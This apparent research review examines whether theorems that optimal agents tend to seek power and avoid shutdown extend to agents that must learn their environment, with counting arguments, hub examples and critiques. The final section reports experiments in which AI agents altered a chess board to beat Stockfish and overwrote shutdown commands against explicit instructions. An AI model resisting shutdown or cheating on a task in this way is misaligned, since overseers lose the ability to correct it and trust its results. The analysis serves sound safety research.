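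A strategy can work across environments without a good model of each one, and it may not be the strategy the developers wanted. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of seeking reward, which can succeed in training whatever the task is. If the training environments were all mazes without loops, following the left wall would also work.

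## Do results about power-seeking hold for agents that must learn?

A family of theorems shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that knows its environment does best for most possible goals by keeping its options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. For an agent that must learn its environment, this conclusion holds only if the agent can find out where its options lead. Even then, we can infer little about trained systems, because the theorems are about how many possible goals favor this behavior and don't establish which goals training produces.

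### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that knows its MDP, which can involve chance, and follows the best policy for its reward function. The agent knows its rewards but the theorist doesn't, so the theorist asks what the best policy looks like for most reward functions.

Suppose an agent can either go to A and stay there, or go to a hub from which it can move on to B, C or D and stay there. Only the reward at the final place matters, and the four places have different rewards, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards, and A gets the highest in 6 of them. In each of those 6, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D makes the hub the better choice. These swaps produce 18 different assignments, so the hub is better in 18 of the 24. If the rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution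 between 0 and 1, the hub is optimal with probability 3/4.

The general theorem applies when one set of options contains a copy of another, so that everything the agent could do with the smaller set has a counterpart in the larger one. For any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, only the places where it can settle matter. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying active leads to many places where it could settle. Most reward functions then favour avoiding shutdown. The argument requires a patient agent, since one that cares only about its next reward gains nothing from options further ahead.

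Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over reward functions, V*(s) is the most the agent can earn from s, R(s) is the reward for being there already, and γ is the discount factor. With uniform rewards, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2, and the hub has a power of 3/4.

Seeking power in this sense isn't always optimal. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three ends, and a second leads to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. The first action gives more power but is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a longer route to the two ends that can be reached either way.

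### Options the agent can't tell apart

In the hub example, the agent knows all four rewards before it chooses. Suppose instead that it knows only that they are uniform draws, and that it can't tell the ends apart even after it reaches the hub. It expects 0.5 from A and 0.5 from whichever end it picks at the hub, so it is indifferent between A and the hub, even though the hub offers three times as many ends.

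Having more options helps the agent only if it knows or can find out something about them. If it can inspect B, C and D from the hub, it can choose the one with the highest reward, which is 0.75 on average, so it prefers the hub to an untested A. If it can inspect only one of them, it takes that one when its reward is above 0.5 and otherwise picks one of the other two, which gives 0.625 on average.

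An agent that can inspect the hub's ends but knows nothing about A always goes to the hub, whereas an agent that knew all four rewards would choose A in a quarter of cases. Ignorance can therefore strengthen the preference for options if the agent has a chance to learn about them. The preference weakens if the hub might be a trap. If the hub has a probability p of being a trap with no reward, it is worth 0.75 × (1 − p), and the agent prefers A once p is above one third.

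Turner and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix. Someone who buys a lottery ticket might pick the winning one, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. The appendix describes an environment with an astronomical number of actions and two rooms. In the left room, half the actions lead to one end and half to another. In the right room, almost every action leads to the same end, but two rare actions each lead to a different one. If the reward for each end is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the right room has more power by the original definition, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones, so its expected reward in the right room is only 1/2, and the left room is better for it.

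The appendix therefore gives a second definition, which replaces the best possible policy with the policy the agent would follow for each reward function. By this measure, an agent at the start of the environment has a power of 0.5 when it knows nothing, 0.75 when it can reach the three easy ends, and 0.83 when it can reach all five, so it can gain power by learning how the environment works.

### Learners that can change course

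*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with "retargetability". It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. In the hub example, the procedure is retargetable if every setting that makes it choose A has several rearrangements that make it choose the hub. If each such setting has n of these rearrangements, and they never coincide, then at least n times as many settings lead to the hub as to A.

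The theorem covers procedures that are far from optimal. An agent that always went to the end with the lowest reward would also choose the hub for three quarters of the assignments. An agent that went to A whatever the rewards would not be retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

One example is a learner that starts without knowing the rewards of five actions, tries each one, records the rewards, and settles on the action with the highest estimate. For any given action, at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards lead the learner to settle on one of the other four as lead it to settle on that one. The theorem therefore applies to this unknown environment, but it is an easy one, because the learner can try every action before settling on one.

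In Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a learning agent tends to leave its starting room only if it can explore well enough. The player starts in one room of a temple, and the reward depends on the items the player holds at the end. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they consider. Rewards elsewhere never affect what it learns, so rearranging them can't make it leave. A better algorithm might reach three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room for a key, the key must carry a higher reward than the sword, and swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword.

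They speculate that more capable learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so will tend to produce agents that seek power. That seems plausible for algorithms that developers want to use for many tasks. However, retargetability is a property of the training process, and any particular trained agent has already been trained on one set of rewards. The theorem doesn't determine which rewards developers will choose, or show that a finished agent would change its behaviour if given a new goal.

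### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't choose rewards at random, and training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the counting argument still works for the goals that remain. They assume that an agent learns some reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that every such function is equally likely.

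Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's training was therefore consistent with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can accept shutdown or do something else. Suppose there are n states it could reach and keep returning to, no reward is negative, and the agent is patient enough. Then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training make it avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

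The proof swaps rewards, as before. If shutdown is optimal, its one-time reward must be larger than the reward in any of the n states, since the agent could collect any of those rewards repeatedly. If we swap the shutdown reward with the reward in one of those states, the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, so it now avoids shutdown. The agent never visited either state in training, so the swapped goal fits the training just as well.

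This result allows for uncertainty about the agent's goal but none about the environment. The agent acts optimally in a situation it has never seen, so it must somehow know how to reach the rewarding states and return to them. A learner that didn't know what lay beyond the shutdown button would be more like the agent that can't tell the hub's ends apart.

### Do trained agents have random goals?

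Turner and colleagues acknowledged from the start that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents often can't observe the whole state, and that designers try to specify good rewards. They wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner later became much more critical of the work, and wrote of regretting "each of the thousands of hours" spent on it. The main objection is that training rewards shape a network's behaviour but needn't give it an internal reward function that it tries to maximise.

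Turner's example is a neural network that learned to steer a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the goal is drawn at random from all those that fit the training. Under that assumption, the goal could reward any square of a new maze, so this behaviour would have been extremely unlikely.

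One reply is that the theorem only has to predict that an agent will avoid shutdown, not what the agent wants. A mouse that wants cheese and one that wants to reach the corner both need to keep moving. This is a reasonable defence of the conclusion, but it relies on the goals that training is likely to produce, so it no longer depends much on the count of all compatible goals.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. If the value it assigns to each possible outcome is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, it is equally likely to prefer either act in a single choice between two. The hub has an advantage only because the agent makes a second, informed choice there. If the agent knows how much it values each end but not which exit from the hub leads where, it must compare A with the average of B, C and D. The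 probability that the hub is better then falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the agent could also go directly to another known end, E, and that its values follow a bell curve. It would then choose the hub with its unmarked exits 29% of the time, and A and E about 35.5% of the time each, because an average of three values is less likely to be extreme than a single value. Not knowing the environment can therefore bias an agent with random desires towards familiar outcomes.

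Gallow also finds biases towards choices that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the second, arguing that an agent can pursue its goals rationally without being required to preserve them. The bias towards having more choices later is also not the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Stopping leaves nothing more to decide, so most plans begin with roulette, and an agent with random desires is likely to play. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

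### How the count depends on the model

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. It can move around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, if A in the hub example were ten harmless rooms, A would contain the best of the 13 ends in 10/13 of cases, or 77%.

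A sensible agent might regard all those rooms as much the same, in which case adding them would make no difference. But if so, the number of states is also a poor guide to what agents will do in the original problem. Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems must either accept that Dreamland would solve the shutdown problem or give up this way of counting.

Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful and seeking enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. An agent maximises the values it has, so how it would act if those values were rearranged doesn't directly predict its behaviour.

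*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the power-seeking results. It accepts that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than another, so the theorems don't help us predict what an agent will do. It argues that they are more likely to be predictive when agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The hub example suggests why. If the agent could also reach A from the hub without losing any reward, going to the hub would be at least as good for every reward function, and we wouldn't need to count how many reward functions favour it. The agent would still have to know that the route existed and was safe.

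### Shutdown and cheating in tests

Some experiments test trained models directly for power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which AI agents played chess against Stockfish, a much stronger program. They occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a request to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

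These results show that trained models can resist shutdown without being optimal or having a full description of their environment. The models may stay active because they can't finish their tasks otherwise, or, more simply, because training has reinforced a habit of removing whatever blocks a task. The theorems are about proportions of goals, so they can't be tested with a few models that had similar training. A closer test would train many agents on randomly rearranged rewards, vary how much each could learn about its options, and count how many avoided shutdown.
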